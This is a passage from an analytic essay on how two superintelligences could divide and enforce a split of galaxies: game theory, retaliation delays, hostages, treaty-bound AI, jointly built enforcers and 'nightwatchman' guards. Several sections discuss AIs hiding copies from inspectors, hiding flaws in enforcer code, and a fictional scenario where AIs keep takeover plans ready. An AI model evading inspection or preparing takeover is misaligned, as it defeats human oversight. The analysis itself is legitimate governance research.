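Small steps also don't help if some holdings matter much more than others. Powell's examples are mountain passes and rivers, and for superintelligences it might be the largest laser array. Giving up one of these could shift the balance suddenly, so B might fight to keep it. Powell finds that the size of the shift needed to cause a war between very patient parties depends on which side makes the demands. In one case any sudden shift may be enough, and in the other it may have to be at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of them, that minimum is 0.25.

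The parties could also renegotiate in stages, first dividing only the resources they can use within, say, 20 years. Forethought notes that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But both parties may race to be in the best position by the renegotiation date, and the original deal may break down before then. The parties would also have to keep reopening the split, so it wouldn't be permanently settled.

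### Whether AI would ease the problem

*Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative essay, argues that AI could end the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power fights a rising one because it can't trust the rising power's promises. The essay credits the central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Rival states have never had an enforcer they could all trust with the weapons needed to bind them. An AI that reliably followed fixed rules indefinitely might fill that role. The states could then give up their weapons in exchange for guaranteed shares.

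According to the essay, small agreements should lead to larger ones, because any party that accepts a permanent settlement prefers it to leaving the balance open to future challenges. Most conflicts of goals should not prevent this, it argues, since even agents with opposite goals would prefer a lottery with the right odds to a destructive war. The exception is agents that value each other's losses for their own sake, a case the writer considers contrived.

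Verification is the weaker part of the argument. The essay admits that inspecting an AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, doesn't reveal what it will do. It also admits that one side could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that every checking mechanism itself needs checking. It responds that the parties need only enough certainty to make the deal better than the alternative, which may be a war or a hopeless disadvantage within months.

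A reader replied that the uncertainty might become intolerable as the stakes rose, and end "in fire" instead of an agreement. The reader also asked why we should expect AI to improve coordination faster than it increased the danger of one side taking everything. The essay concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, and says that one actor may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still working out how to trust one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* places its risk of pre-emptive war in that period, before any state has superintelligence.

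The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. In the growth example, A had about ten years before waiting became too dangerous. If both economies grew ten times as fast, A would have about one year. Superintelligences could negotiate much faster than human governments, but they might still need months or years to inspect factories, search for hidden weapons and build machinery that both sides trusted.

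Even if the essay is right, any resulting split would not be self-enforcing. In both futures the essay considers most likely, a single actor ends up with all the weapons, either because it outgrew its rivals or because they agreed to hand their weapons over.

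## Patience, delay and the threat of retaliation

Two parties with no enforcer above them might still keep a split because each expects the other to punish a breach. Game theorists usually explain this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both parties do well if both keep the deal, but each would do better by cheating while the other keeps it. Suppose each party keeps the deal until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Cheating then brings a gain in one round and a loss in every later one, so a party that cares enough about later rounds keeps the deal.

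People in laboratories behave roughly this way. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had subjects play the game with a fixed chance of another round. They cheated significantly less when that chance was higher, and the size of the effect closely followed the theory.

But the theory allows many outcomes besides a fair peace. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, note that when players care a lot about the future, the set of possible equilibria is "essentially unrestricted". A 60-40 split, a much more lopsided split and permanent hostility can all be equilibria between patient parties.

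### How delay weakens the threat

Suppose A gains g a year by cheating, starting immediately. B's punishment begins after T years, and from then on A is worse off by l a year than if it had kept the deal. A discounts the future at a rate of r a year, which means that it values a benefit t years away at e^(-rt) times its size. The years of cheating are then worth g(1 − e^(-rT))/r to A today, and the punishment costs it l × e^(-rT)/r. A keeps the deal if the punishment costs at least as much as the cheating gains, which simplifies to

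e^(-rT) ≥ g/(g + l)

If g and l are equal, A must care at least half as much about what happens T years from now as about what happens today to be deterred. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the news of a breach and a laser beam sent in reply take 5 million years in total, so the discount rate r has to be below about 1.4 × 10^-7 a year. A party that discounted at 1 percent a year, which would be patient for a human government, would be deterred only by punishment that came within 69 years, so its rival would have to live within about 35 light years.

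| Distance between rivals | Delay before punishment | Highest r if punishment equals the gain | Highest r if punishment is a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 20 years | 3.5 × 10^-2 | 4.8 × 10^-3 |
| 50,000 light years | 100,000 years | 6.9 × 10^-6 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 1.9 × 10^-8 |

A superintelligence might meet even the strictest of these limits, since a paperclip maker may not discount future paperclips at all. However, any chance that the deal will collapse for unrelated reasons has the same effect as impatience, because a party has less to lose by cheating on a deal that may not last. If both parties put that chance at one in a thousand per century, it adds about 10^-5 a year to r. That alone is about 70 times the limit for rivals in the Milky Way and Andromeda.

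False alarms count toward the same total. If B might mistake a natural event for a breach and start punishing A forever, such mistakes must happen less often than about once every 7 million years, even if nothing else threatens the deal. A temporary punishment would limit the damage from a false alarm, but with g equal to l, even a perfectly patient A would cheat unless the punishment lasted at least as long as the delay before it, which is 5 million years here.

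A's patience does not deter breaches that B never notices. If the loss from punishment (l) equals the gain from a breach (g), a perfectly patient A keeps the deal only if B has at least a 50 percent chance of noticing. If the loss is a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be at least 91 percent. Retaliation therefore works better against the theft of a galaxy than against hidden growth.

Cosmic expansion also limits how long the threat of retaliation lasts, because retaliating against another group of galaxies requires a second trip after the attack arrives. On the cosmological figures used earlier, there is a period of about 12 billion years in which A's attack can still reach B but B's reply can no longer reach A, unless B has forces stationed closer. Nothing could return to A from territory captured in that period, so A would gain from attacking only if it could use the territory on the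 spot, as a paperclip maker could. If both sides expect the deal to break down then, each has less to lose by breaking it earlier. Dal Bó's subjects likewise cooperated more when another round was always possible than when they knew which round would be the last.

### Punishing a rival that can defend itself

Strong defenses protect a cheater as well as its victim. If the breach is an attack on B's territory, the cheater's protection may not matter much, because the same defenses reduce what A can take. If g and l both fall to a tenth of their former size, the limit on r does not change, and A has little reason to attack.

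Strong defenses matter more on the frontier. Suppose A settles galaxies that the treaty assigned to B but that B has not reached. Nobody is there to resist, so strong defenses don't reduce A's gain, but they make it much harder for B to hurt A in return. If A's loss from retaliation, l, shrinks to a hundredth of its gain from cheating, g, the limit on the discount rate r falls to about 2 × 10^-9 a year for rivals as far apart as the Milky Way and Andromeda. A can also prepare for the punishment by dispersing its industry before it cheats, and B would see the change only 2.5 million years later.

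If offense is so strong that a victim loses everything in the first attack, the victim can't retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Retaliation is most useful when each side can badly hurt the other but can't destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two parties would be in this position if each kept some industry in exposed Dyson spheres and some in scattered habitats, though either could make itself safer by dispersing the industry in its Dyson spheres.

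B must also want to punish A once it learns of the breach. By then the galaxies are gone, a war would use up resources, and both sides might prefer to sign a new treaty. If A expects B to forgive it, the threat won't deter it. An agent that could bind itself in advance to retaliate would avoid this problem, but it would also have to respond to false alarms.

Retaliation in kind may work better than war. If A takes ten of B's unsettled galaxies, B can take ten of A's. A has good reason to expect this because B gains by doing it, and A has no defenses in those galaxies because it hasn't reached them yet. A then loses about as much as it gained. The threat only works while there are unsettled galaxies that B can reach before A does, so it weakens as more galaxies are settled.

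### When patience favors war

If war can remove a rival permanently, patience can make peace less stable. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict over time and finds that the outcome is less efficient when the agents value the future more. Faster potential growth, larger starting resources and more effective fighting also reduce efficiency. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains how patience can lead to war even between parties that make no mistakes and have no secrets. If a party that is ahead of its rival today is likely to stay ahead, victory brings "long-term, compounding rewards" that the party would give up by settling peacefully.

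Suppose two equal parties split an output of 100 equally in each period and each spends 20 on arms, leaving each with 30. A war would destroy 40 percent of one period's output. After that, the winner of a fair coin toss takes everything and no longer needs arms, and the loser gets nothing.

In the period of the war, each party expects half of the remaining 60, minus the 20 it has already spent on arms, which is 10. In every later period it expects 50, an even chance of 100. Let δ be the discount factor, the value of a benefit one period from now as a fraction of its value today. War pays if

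10 + 50δ/(1 − δ) > 30/(1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is above 0.5. War costs each side 20 once and saves it an average of 20 in every later period. At δ = 0.99, peace is worth 3,000 to each party and war is worth 4,960.

No payment between the parties can prevent this war, because above δ = 0.5 the two together expect more from war than from peace. The bargaining range is empty, even though neither party is rising or declining. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, derived the general condition. If D is the output that war destroys and eA and eB are what the two sides spend on arms per period, war pays when

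δ > D/(eA + eB + D)

McBride and Skaperdas say their result contrasts with the repeated-game argument for peace but does not contradict it, because in their model the loser cannot punish the winner later. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009), adds that where peace backed by threats is also possible, peace and war are probably both equilibria for some discount factors. It also notes that many of these peaceful equilibria depend on punishments that both sides would want to cancel when the time came.

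The world wars have been offered as possible examples of fighting for a permanent advantage. In the First World War, both sides knew a great deal about each other's strength once trench warfare reached a stalemate, but they kept fighting, perhaps for the chance of lasting dominance. In the Second, the Allies wanted to defeat Germany and Japan so thoroughly that neither could recover. These interpretations of history do not test the model.

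Taken literally, the example predicts far too much war. McBride and Skaperdas report that countries spent about 2.5 percent of their GDP on their militaries on average in 2007. If the two parties in the example spent that fraction of their output, and each period lasted a year, either party would do better by fighting than by keeping the peace if it discounted the future at less than about 6 percent a year. Most neighboring states don't fight each other under those conditions, probably because real wars often destroy much more than 40 percent of one year's output and seldom eliminate the loser.

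### What could keep patient parties at peace

Defense-dominance makes war less attractive in two ways. First, each side needs fewer arms to guard its share, so it would save less by eliminating its rival. If each side needed only 1 unit of arms instead of 20, war would be worthwhile only above δ = 0.95. Second, a decisive victory is less likely. If arms stayed at 20 but a war had only a 1 percent chance of eliminating either side, the threshold would be 0.99. With both changes, it would be 0.9995.

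However, a superintelligence could easily be more patient than that. If each period lasts a century, a party patient enough to be deterred by punishment 5 million years away would have a discount factor of at least 0.99998, so it would still fight. Only a defense that left no chance of victory, or that needed no upkeep, would completely remove the incentive to fight.

McBride and Skaperdas also let the parties choose how much to arm, using the contest function in which m is decisiveness. If war again destroys 40 percent of one period's output, war is the better choice when the discount factor δ exceeds 0.39 for m = 1, or 0.72 for m = 0.1. Less decisive fighting therefore favors peace. Greater patience also makes the prize more valuable, so both sides arm more. If war destroys half of one period's output, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's arms spending.

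Permanent destruction would change the result more. The example assumes that output recovers fully after a war, but energy burned in a war between galaxies is gone forever. If the war permanently reduced output by 40 percent, the winner would get 60 per period and each party's expected share would be 30, the same as under the split. Adding the losses during the war, no amount of patience would make war worthwhile. When each party devotes only 1 unit to arms, a permanent loss of 2 percent is enough to prevent war. The stability of a split between patient, well-defended parties therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker could win without permanently damaging the resources.

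Attitudes to risk also matter. A party that valued each period's output by its square root would prefer a guaranteed output of 30 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, while a risk-neutral paperclip maker would take the gamble.

A third party can also reduce the reward for winning. If the winner still had to spend 20 per period on arms against a third party, war would be worthwhile only above δ = 0.67. If the winner had to spend 40, as much as both sides together spent before the war, it would save nothing and war would never be worthwhile. The third party could be another civilization, or the possibility that one might arrive could be enough. Two superintelligences confident that they were alone in the reachable universe would have more reason to fight.

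McBride and Skaperdas suggest that courts or other third parties may be needed to enforce long-term agreements on arms. Such institutions take time and resources to build, but patient parties have the most to gain from building them. So patience might lead two superintelligences to create an enforcer instead of starting a war, provided they could trust it.

### What people do in experiments

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at UCLA. In each match, two players competed for a prize of 100 points per round, and each paid a fee of 30 points that represented spending on arms. Each player chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, they shared the prize equally in every round, and each kept 20 points after the fee. If either chose to flip, a coin toss picked one player to receive the whole prize in all later rounds without paying the fee, and the conflict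 destroyed 30 points in the first round. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Flipping had the higher expected payoff for a risk-neutral player when that chance was above one-third.

The students flipped 27 percent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63 percent when the chance was 0.5 and 66 percent when it was 0.75. Because either player could force a conflict, pairs settled peacefully in only 51, 13 and 8 percent of matches, respectively. The small increase in flipping between 0.5 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. Of the students who could explain why a longer game favored flipping, 67 percent followed the predicted pattern, compared with 20 percent of the others.

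This is good evidence that people notice when a long future makes conflict worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about whether rivals would keep a deal, because players chose only once and the loser could not retaliate. At a continuation chance of 0.75, flipping was worth 155 points on average and splitting was worth 80, so the students were mainly deciding whether to take a gamble with a higher average return.

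Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's account of preventive war. Player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1 in each period. If B refused, each lost 0.2, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in all later periods. A's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 afterwards, so B had a reason to refuse early. The probability that the game continued for another period was 0.3 for one group of 36 subjects and 0.7 for a second group of 36. In theory, B should accept an offer of 0.73 when that probability is 0.3, but refuse even the entire prize when it is 0.7.

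The effect was in the predicted direction but weaker than the theory predicted. Subjects played through all their opponents twice. Across both runs, they rejected 53 percent of first offers in the shorter game and 58 percent in the longer one, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second run the rates were 51 and 63 percent, a larger difference but still not significant by the usual standard. The difference was clear only for generous offers. In the second run, subjects rejected 35 percent of offers of 0.7 or more in the shorter game and 61 percent in the longer one.

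Many of the other rejections in the shorter game probably had a simpler cause, which was that the offers were too low. Even in the second run they averaged only 0.63, below the minimum B should have accepted. Two later experiments, reported in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), also found some support for the standard theory. They used skin conductance to measure how strongly subjects reacted to changes in bargaining power.

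Other experiments give more reason to expect peace. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* reports that people often avoid conflict by sticking to the outcome of a settlement procedure even when nothing binds them to it. They may do so out of a human sense of fairness that a paperclip maker would lack.

Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, let players choose between producing resources and taking them from others. When players met only once, letting losers destroy their own resources could reduce the effort players put into taking, which supports the idea that a scorched-earth threat can deter attack. When players met repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into taking because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a costly period of conflict. To reach peace, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and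 refrain from taking a defeated opponent's resources. Two superintelligences could copy that strategy only if each could see the other make itself vulnerable, which is hard across light years and without inspections.

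## Ways to enforce a split, and what they cost

If a split rests only on patience and threats, each party can decide at any moment whether it is still worth keeping. The parties can also take measures in advance that make a breach harder, easier to notice, or more damaging to the party that commits it. They could leave an empty zone along the border, keep weapons that would survive a first strike, exchange hostages, alter their own designs, or build an enforcer together. Once verification ends, the most useful measures are those that require very little information about what happens inside the other party's share.

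### Buffer zones

A buffer zone is a region that both parties agree to leave empty. Each party only has to watch the zone, and anything the other puts there is a breach, so neither has to judge whether a distant factory is making telescopes or weapons.

If the treaty allows sensors in the zone, the zone can also provide warning of an attack. If a sensor at the far edge spots a projectile traveling at 0.9c, the zone has to be about 900 light years wide to give the defender a century's notice. For a projectile at 0.99c, it has to be about 9,900 light years wide.

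The parties give up the use of everything in the zone. A strip 900 light years wide through the middle of a galaxy 100,000 light years across covers about 1 percent of the disk, and one 9,900 light years wide covers about 13 percent. Between groups of galaxies, a zone of either width would contain almost nothing, so the parties would lose almost nothing.

A buffer zone gives the victim of a breach more time, but the victim still has to respond. The zone gives no warning of laser attacks. Inside a galaxy, the stars' different orbital speeds would gradually distort it. Its unused stars might also tempt whichever party could reach them first. The parties could strip the zone of useful matter before they withdrew, but they would then have to agree on how to divide that matter.

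### Borders that both parties can find

A border also has to be clear enough that both parties place it in the same spot after millions of years without communicating. The political scientists David Carter and Hein Goemans (2011) found that new borders drawn by states in the twentieth century led to fewer territorial disputes when they followed earlier administrative lines, such as the edge of a former province. The disputes that did arise were also less likely to become military confrontations. One explanation is that an old line is a focal point, an answer people can settle on without talking because it stands out.

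Other galaxies have no former provinces, but some lines there would still stand out. Two superintelligences would probably agree on where one group of galaxies ends and the next begins, and colonies too far apart to exchange more than a few messages could work this out separately. An obvious border also makes small thefts harder to excuse. A party that takes even one star beyond a wide natural gap can't claim a mapping error, as it could with an arbitrary line, so the theft shows that it no longer respects the border.

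The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna (2003) compared about fifty ceasefires in wars between states after 1946. Peace tended to last longer when the agreement included demilitarized zones, guarantees from a third party, peacekeepers, or joint commissions for settling disputes. This was true even after she accounted for other things that affected how hard peace was to keep.

These studies offer only modest support for using the same devices between superintelligences. They cover decades, not millions of years. Outsiders supplied the guarantees and the peacekeepers, and two superintelligences may have no outsiders. States may also accept stronger terms when they already want peace, and statistics can only partly correct for this. The case for clear lines and empty zones applies better to superintelligences than the case for peacekeepers, because it depends less on who the parties are.

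### Weapons in reserve and hostages

Retaliation can deter an attack only if some of the victim's weapons would survive it. If each hidden launcher independently has only a 1 percent chance of surviving, a party needs about 690 of them to be 99.9 percent sure that at least one will survive. But if the attacker works out how its rival chooses hiding places, it could destroy them all, and hiding more launchers the same way would not help.

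The launchers have to detect an attack and identify who sent it. Identifying the attacker is easy if there are only two parties and both fully control their colonies. The launchers punish the attacker but do not restore what the victim lost. Unlike empty space, a hidden launcher can also be used to start a war as easily as to respond to one. A rival that learned of the launchers but could not inspect them would have to prepare for both uses.

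Hostages make punishment faster. Each party places something it values inside the other's share, and the holder destroys it if the owner breaks the treaty. If A attacked B's territory in Andromeda and B kept A's hostage nearby, B could respond at once instead of sending a beam that takes 2.5 million years to arrive.

The hostage has to be worth enough to its owner that the risk of losing it deters a breach. Suppose A would gain 5 units from a breach and B would notice it half the time. A's hostage then has to be worth at least 10 units to A. It should also be worth little to B, because otherwise B could falsely claim a breach and keep the hostage. A store of finished paperclips nearly meets both conditions. The paperclip maker values every paperclip, wherever it is, while the thumbtack maker would get only the metal. Storing them in the rival's territory would take few of the paperclip maker's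 resources beyond those needed for transport.

B could still threaten to melt the paperclips unless A handed over more territory. Such extortion is less attractive if each party holds a hostage of equal value. Hostages also don't protect against a war that A expects to win quickly, since A could recover them afterwards. A party could not offer one of its own minds as a hostage if it had kept a copy of that mind. The legal article *How to Count AIs* notes that AIs can copy, split and merge at will, which makes it hard even to tell which AI did something.

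Some divisions create hostages without any extra arrangement. If each party owns a fixed fraction of every galaxy, all of each party's colonies are within the other's reach, but this also makes surprise attacks easier.

### Changing the parties themselves

The parties could each alter their own design so that they would never breach the split, instead of relying on punishment. They would have to examine each other closely when they signed, but not afterwards, so this method suits a split without ongoing verification better than any other.

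*Treaty-Following AI* proposes something similar for states. A state's AI agents would loyally follow its instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. This is meant to make promises credible when monitoring would be too intrusive, when a state might later stop sharing the benefits of AI as agreed, or when AI agents might exploit loopholes. According to the article, technical, legal and political obstacles remain.

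In the article, the state gives the orders and the agent can refuse them. A superintelligence plays both roles, so it would have to bind whatever part of itself makes decisions, along with every copy and every successor. An unaltered hidden copy would be free to break the treaty. Suppose inspectors have a 99 percent chance of finding each hidden copy. If A has hidden 100 copies, the chance that the inspectors find all of them is only 37 percent, and with 1,000 copies it is close to zero.

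If the alteration made A want the treaty to last, A would have its own reason to hunt down the copies it had hidden, and it would know where to look. A hidden copy would start with almost no resources, in territory that the altered A controlled. The copy would be most dangerous if A had hidden factories or weapons with it.

Loopholes are harder to deal with, because a treaty written today can't name every weapon that the parties will invent. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses two ways for agents to interpret a treaty. The agents could apply the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty could set special rules and create a body to settle disputes. Parties in different galaxies could not wait for a distant court to rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest storing a mind that understands the rules' purpose and starting a fresh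 copy for each unclear case. Each colony could carry the same stored mind and use it to settle such cases locally.

Changes that bind a party to the treaty may also limit what else it can do. An agent that refuses every action that might breach the treaty will refuse some harmless ones, and it may have to avoid redesigning itself in ways that could loosen the restriction. An agent bound never to strike first is an easier target if the other party's restriction turns out to be fake.

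### An enforcer built by both sides

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered treaties enforced by AI built for that purpose. Such an AI could in principle care only about the treaty, like the enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides*. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly suggest that groups with different values could jointly design an AI that embodies a compromise and give it the military power to enforce that compromise.

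In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom wants to avoid arms races and a wasteful race to colonize space. An enforcer could save the parties much of the resources they would use on both. In the symmetric contest over a prize of 100 units, with m at 1, each party uses 25 units on arms and ends up with 25 on average. If an enforcer made those arms unnecessary and used 10 units itself, each party would end up with 45.

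How closely the enforcer has to watch depends on how strong it is. Suppose it holds 10 units of weapons and wants to be 99 percent sure of defeating a party that starts to arm. If decisiveness (m) is 3, it has to act before the party has built about 2.2 units, and if m is 1, before the party has built about 0.1. High decisiveness, which threatens an unguarded split, therefore helps an enforcer that is already ahead. An enforcer that couldn't see inside the parties' shares would need enough weapons to defeat anything they might have built in secret.

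Both parties also have to trust the enforcer. If B could hide a flaw in its code, B might gain everything without a war. Each party could build half of the enforcer and let it act only when both halves agreed, but then a cheater's half could block any action against the cheater. If either half could act alone, each party would in effect have a weapon pointed at the other. So the parties need a single design that both understand completely, and hardware that neither can tamper with.

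In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs agree to divide space beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25 percent each. The three design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms control treaty and, secretly, their own division of space.

The main difficulty is hardware, because Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Factories therefore make new chips that can run nothing else, which takes nearly a year. Until the chips are ready, inspectors shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining processors. Governments try to keep undeclared computing below 5 percent of the total and search for biological weapons. The deal could collapse at any time during that year, and two of the three AIs keep takeover plans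 ready in case it does. Even at the end, all three are only fairly sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they meant to give it.

The scenario is fictional, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says its pace seems a bit too fast and too optimistic. Still, it shows a drawback that the contest models leave out. The parties have to weaken themselves before the enforcer is strong enough to protect them, and for a while they depend on crude inspection.

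### A nightwatchman on every probe

Consensus-1 has to guard only one planet at first, but an enforcer for a split between galaxies would have to be everywhere. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until that year (covered in Axios' *First look*, 2026). A supplement to *AI 2040* on governing space suggests that every probe sent to another star system could carry a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to stop the new colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others.

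Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this suggestion more fully. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose nightwatchman state protects people and property, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. The proposal is meant for a human civilization spreading through space, but two superintelligences dividing galaxies would face many of the same problems.

Forethought argues that punishment from afar is a weak way to enforce a split. It would come after a long delay, it would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and whoever controls each neighboring galaxy would rather strengthen their own defenses and leave the job to someone else. With only two parties, the victim has nobody else to leave it to, but the delay is just as long. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and has to prevent breaches before they happen.

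The enforcer would still be necessary even if defenses were strong. Strong defenses protect settled territory, but they do not stop a race for unclaimed stars or an experiment that destroys everything around it. They also prevent outsiders from stopping a civilization that creates suffering on an enormous scale.

The nightwatchman would work as follows:

1. Before any probes leave, the settlers decide on the nightwatchman's design and rules. They may wait until they are close to technological maturity, when they know better which dangers it has to prevent.
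2. Each probe carries a nightwatchman, which keeps a decisive military advantage in the colony that the probe founds. To do this, it monitors the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, which must either share its goals or be unable to interfere with it.
3. It audits how the colony uses computers and other resources, and blocks prohibited activities.
4. No probe may leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, or in violation of any rules against racing.
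5. It accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman receives a warning to look out for it.

Putting a guard on board every probe solves a problem that defeats most frontier treaties, which is that the enforcer is too far away to stop a violation. If B tries to send settlers to a galaxy on A's list, A's own probe may be millions of years away, but the guard already with B would prevent the launch. The parties would have to make sure that no probe had ever left without a guard, including any launched in secret before the treaty.

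The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, if Andy runs copies of Earl in return. From a distance, the two kinds of computing may look the same. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out until he has kept his side of the bargain for about 2 million years. A nightwatchman in Andy's galaxy could check on Earl's behalf. Two superintelligences could use the same service to trade territory, such as distant galaxies that one of them barely values. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for public goods such as defense against aliens.

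The nightwatchman enforces claims, but something else has to settle who owns what. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes some of the AI 2040 team's ideas for doing this, including tradable claims and a staged release of resources, with 10 percent distributed now, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. According to the critique, the team recognized that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will compete for position instead of working together to reduce risk.

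The critic would prefer to ban the sale of claims, or allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a future process. Allocating in stages would postpone much of the fight, but the stakes would rise with each round. In a flat galactic disk, the second shell covers three times the area of the first, and the tenth covers 19 times as much. A reader pointed out that people could win a larger allocation by cloning themselves. Two superintelligences could avoid this by fixing each party's share regardless of how many copies it made.

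### What could go wrong with the nightwatchman

Forethought's own first objection is lock-in, because a code that is too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress forever. If the code is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue settlers will find a way around it or rewrite it. Two rival superintelligences could reopen the split by changing the code, so they might want to fix the borders permanently and let only the list of dangerous technologies grow.

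Identical nightwatchmen could also share a flaw and all fail in the same way, which is dangerous because each holds decisive power over its colony. Forethought suggests using different designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, every colony has a 1 percent chance of losing its protection at the same time as all the others. With 100 independent designs, each guarding a hundredth of the colonies, the expected loss is the same. Total failure becomes practically impossible, but the chance that at least one design fails rises to 63 percent. One well-tested design would therefore be safer if a single unguarded colony could destroy the universe, while many designs would be better if it could only steal some nearby stars. Enforcing a resource split mostly means preventing theft,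 which favors using different designs unless something like vacuum decay turns out to be possible.

The last objection is that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in every star system, which is incompatible with some ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman could watch for dangerous activities without interfering in anything else, and that future AI systems might be provably limited to this task. It calls this a crux, and would probably oppose the proposal if such guarantees were impossible. Rival superintelligences would instead worry that a guard that can see everything in A's share could tell B where A is weak. The guard would have to be designed to act on what it sees without passing the information on.

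Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star system and, ideally, cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies so far apart that a disaster in one could not spread to another. Forethought adds that most lives might be lived after the shutdown, so the surveillance would affect only a small fraction of them, although the shutdown would also end the nightwatchmen's protection against suffering.

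Guards in the Perseus-Pisces supercluster would be on duty for about 75 billion years, on the earlier figures. In the Local Group, which will never drift apart, guards could not safely switch off while both parties had territory there. Two superintelligences that want a temporary enforcer therefore have another reason to take separate groups of galaxies.

### Staying the same agent

Every device so far assumes that the parties keep the goals they had when they signed. If a paperclip maker signs a treaty with a thumbtack maker and then slowly turns into an agent that hates thumbtacks, it may no longer prefer the split to war, and a hostage made of paperclips no longer restrains it.

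Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could preserve goals far better than human institutions have. Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years but lasted 12, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish conquest. Invasion, succession, new technology and rebellion have all brought down states or changed their values. An AI doesn't age, and an institution run by loyal AIs has no generals who might lead a coup. Aging may matter less than people suppose, however, since an analysis by Sandberg, which they cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without it.

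Copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. If each stored copy of a goal has a 1 percent chance of getting a particular bit wrong before the next repair, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of error to about 0.03 percent. With 21 copies, it is about 3 in 10^17. More efficient codes can do the same with less storage. The extra work needed to keep errors rare in computation grows only slightly faster than the computation itself.

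All of this depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits one computer can damage all its bits at once, so the copies should be in different places. A rival that deliberately altered most of the copies would defeat the vote.

Error correction also can't stop a goal from changing through ordinary learning. An AI has to learn about the world to act well, and if its goals are mixed in with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, new experience might shift them. The meaning of its goals could also change as its concepts change. For example, an AI built to make paperclips might discover new physics and have to decide again what counts as a paperclip.

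Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards against drift. An institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their conclusions. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid philosophy or halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but they cannot rule out every source of it.

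If one party to a split stopped learning in order to protect its goals, it would fall behind a rival that kept learning, and the shift in power could lead to war. The argument that an institution could last for millions or trillions of years also assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. An enforcer with a decisive advantage would have that dominance, but neither party to an equal split would.

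Distance creates more chances for drift. Suppose A's share consists of 10,000 isolated groups of colonies, and each has a one in a billion chance of breaking away every million years. Over 10 billion years, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one does. If the chance is one in a million instead, about 100 groups will break away. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that some star systems will go badly wrong, while Finnveden and his co-authors think that separated colonies could all stay true to the original values. These views are compatible because Forethought describes diverse societies whose cultures evolve, while Finnveden and his co-authors describe institutions designed not to change.

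A colony that has broken away from A might attack B even though A has kept the treaty. If B retaliates against A, it punishes a party that kept its promise and may start a war neither wanted. If B doesn't retaliate, A can order attacks and blame them on rebels. The treaty could make A responsible for everything that originates in its territory, whoever controls it. A would then have a strong reason to keep its colonies loyal, but it might be unable to stop a rebellion it won't hear about for a million years.

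Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that states on Earth become less able to enforce the law as dangerous technology spreads to small groups, and sees only one plausible escape, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. A split would come under the same kind of pressure if its colonies drifted apart in what they want and believe. Local enforcers could stop a breakaway colony from launching an attack, but only if they did not drift themselves. That is probably easier for an enforcer, because it has to preserve only a short list of prohibitions rather than everything a party wants and believes.

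### Whether a shared enforcer is already a merger

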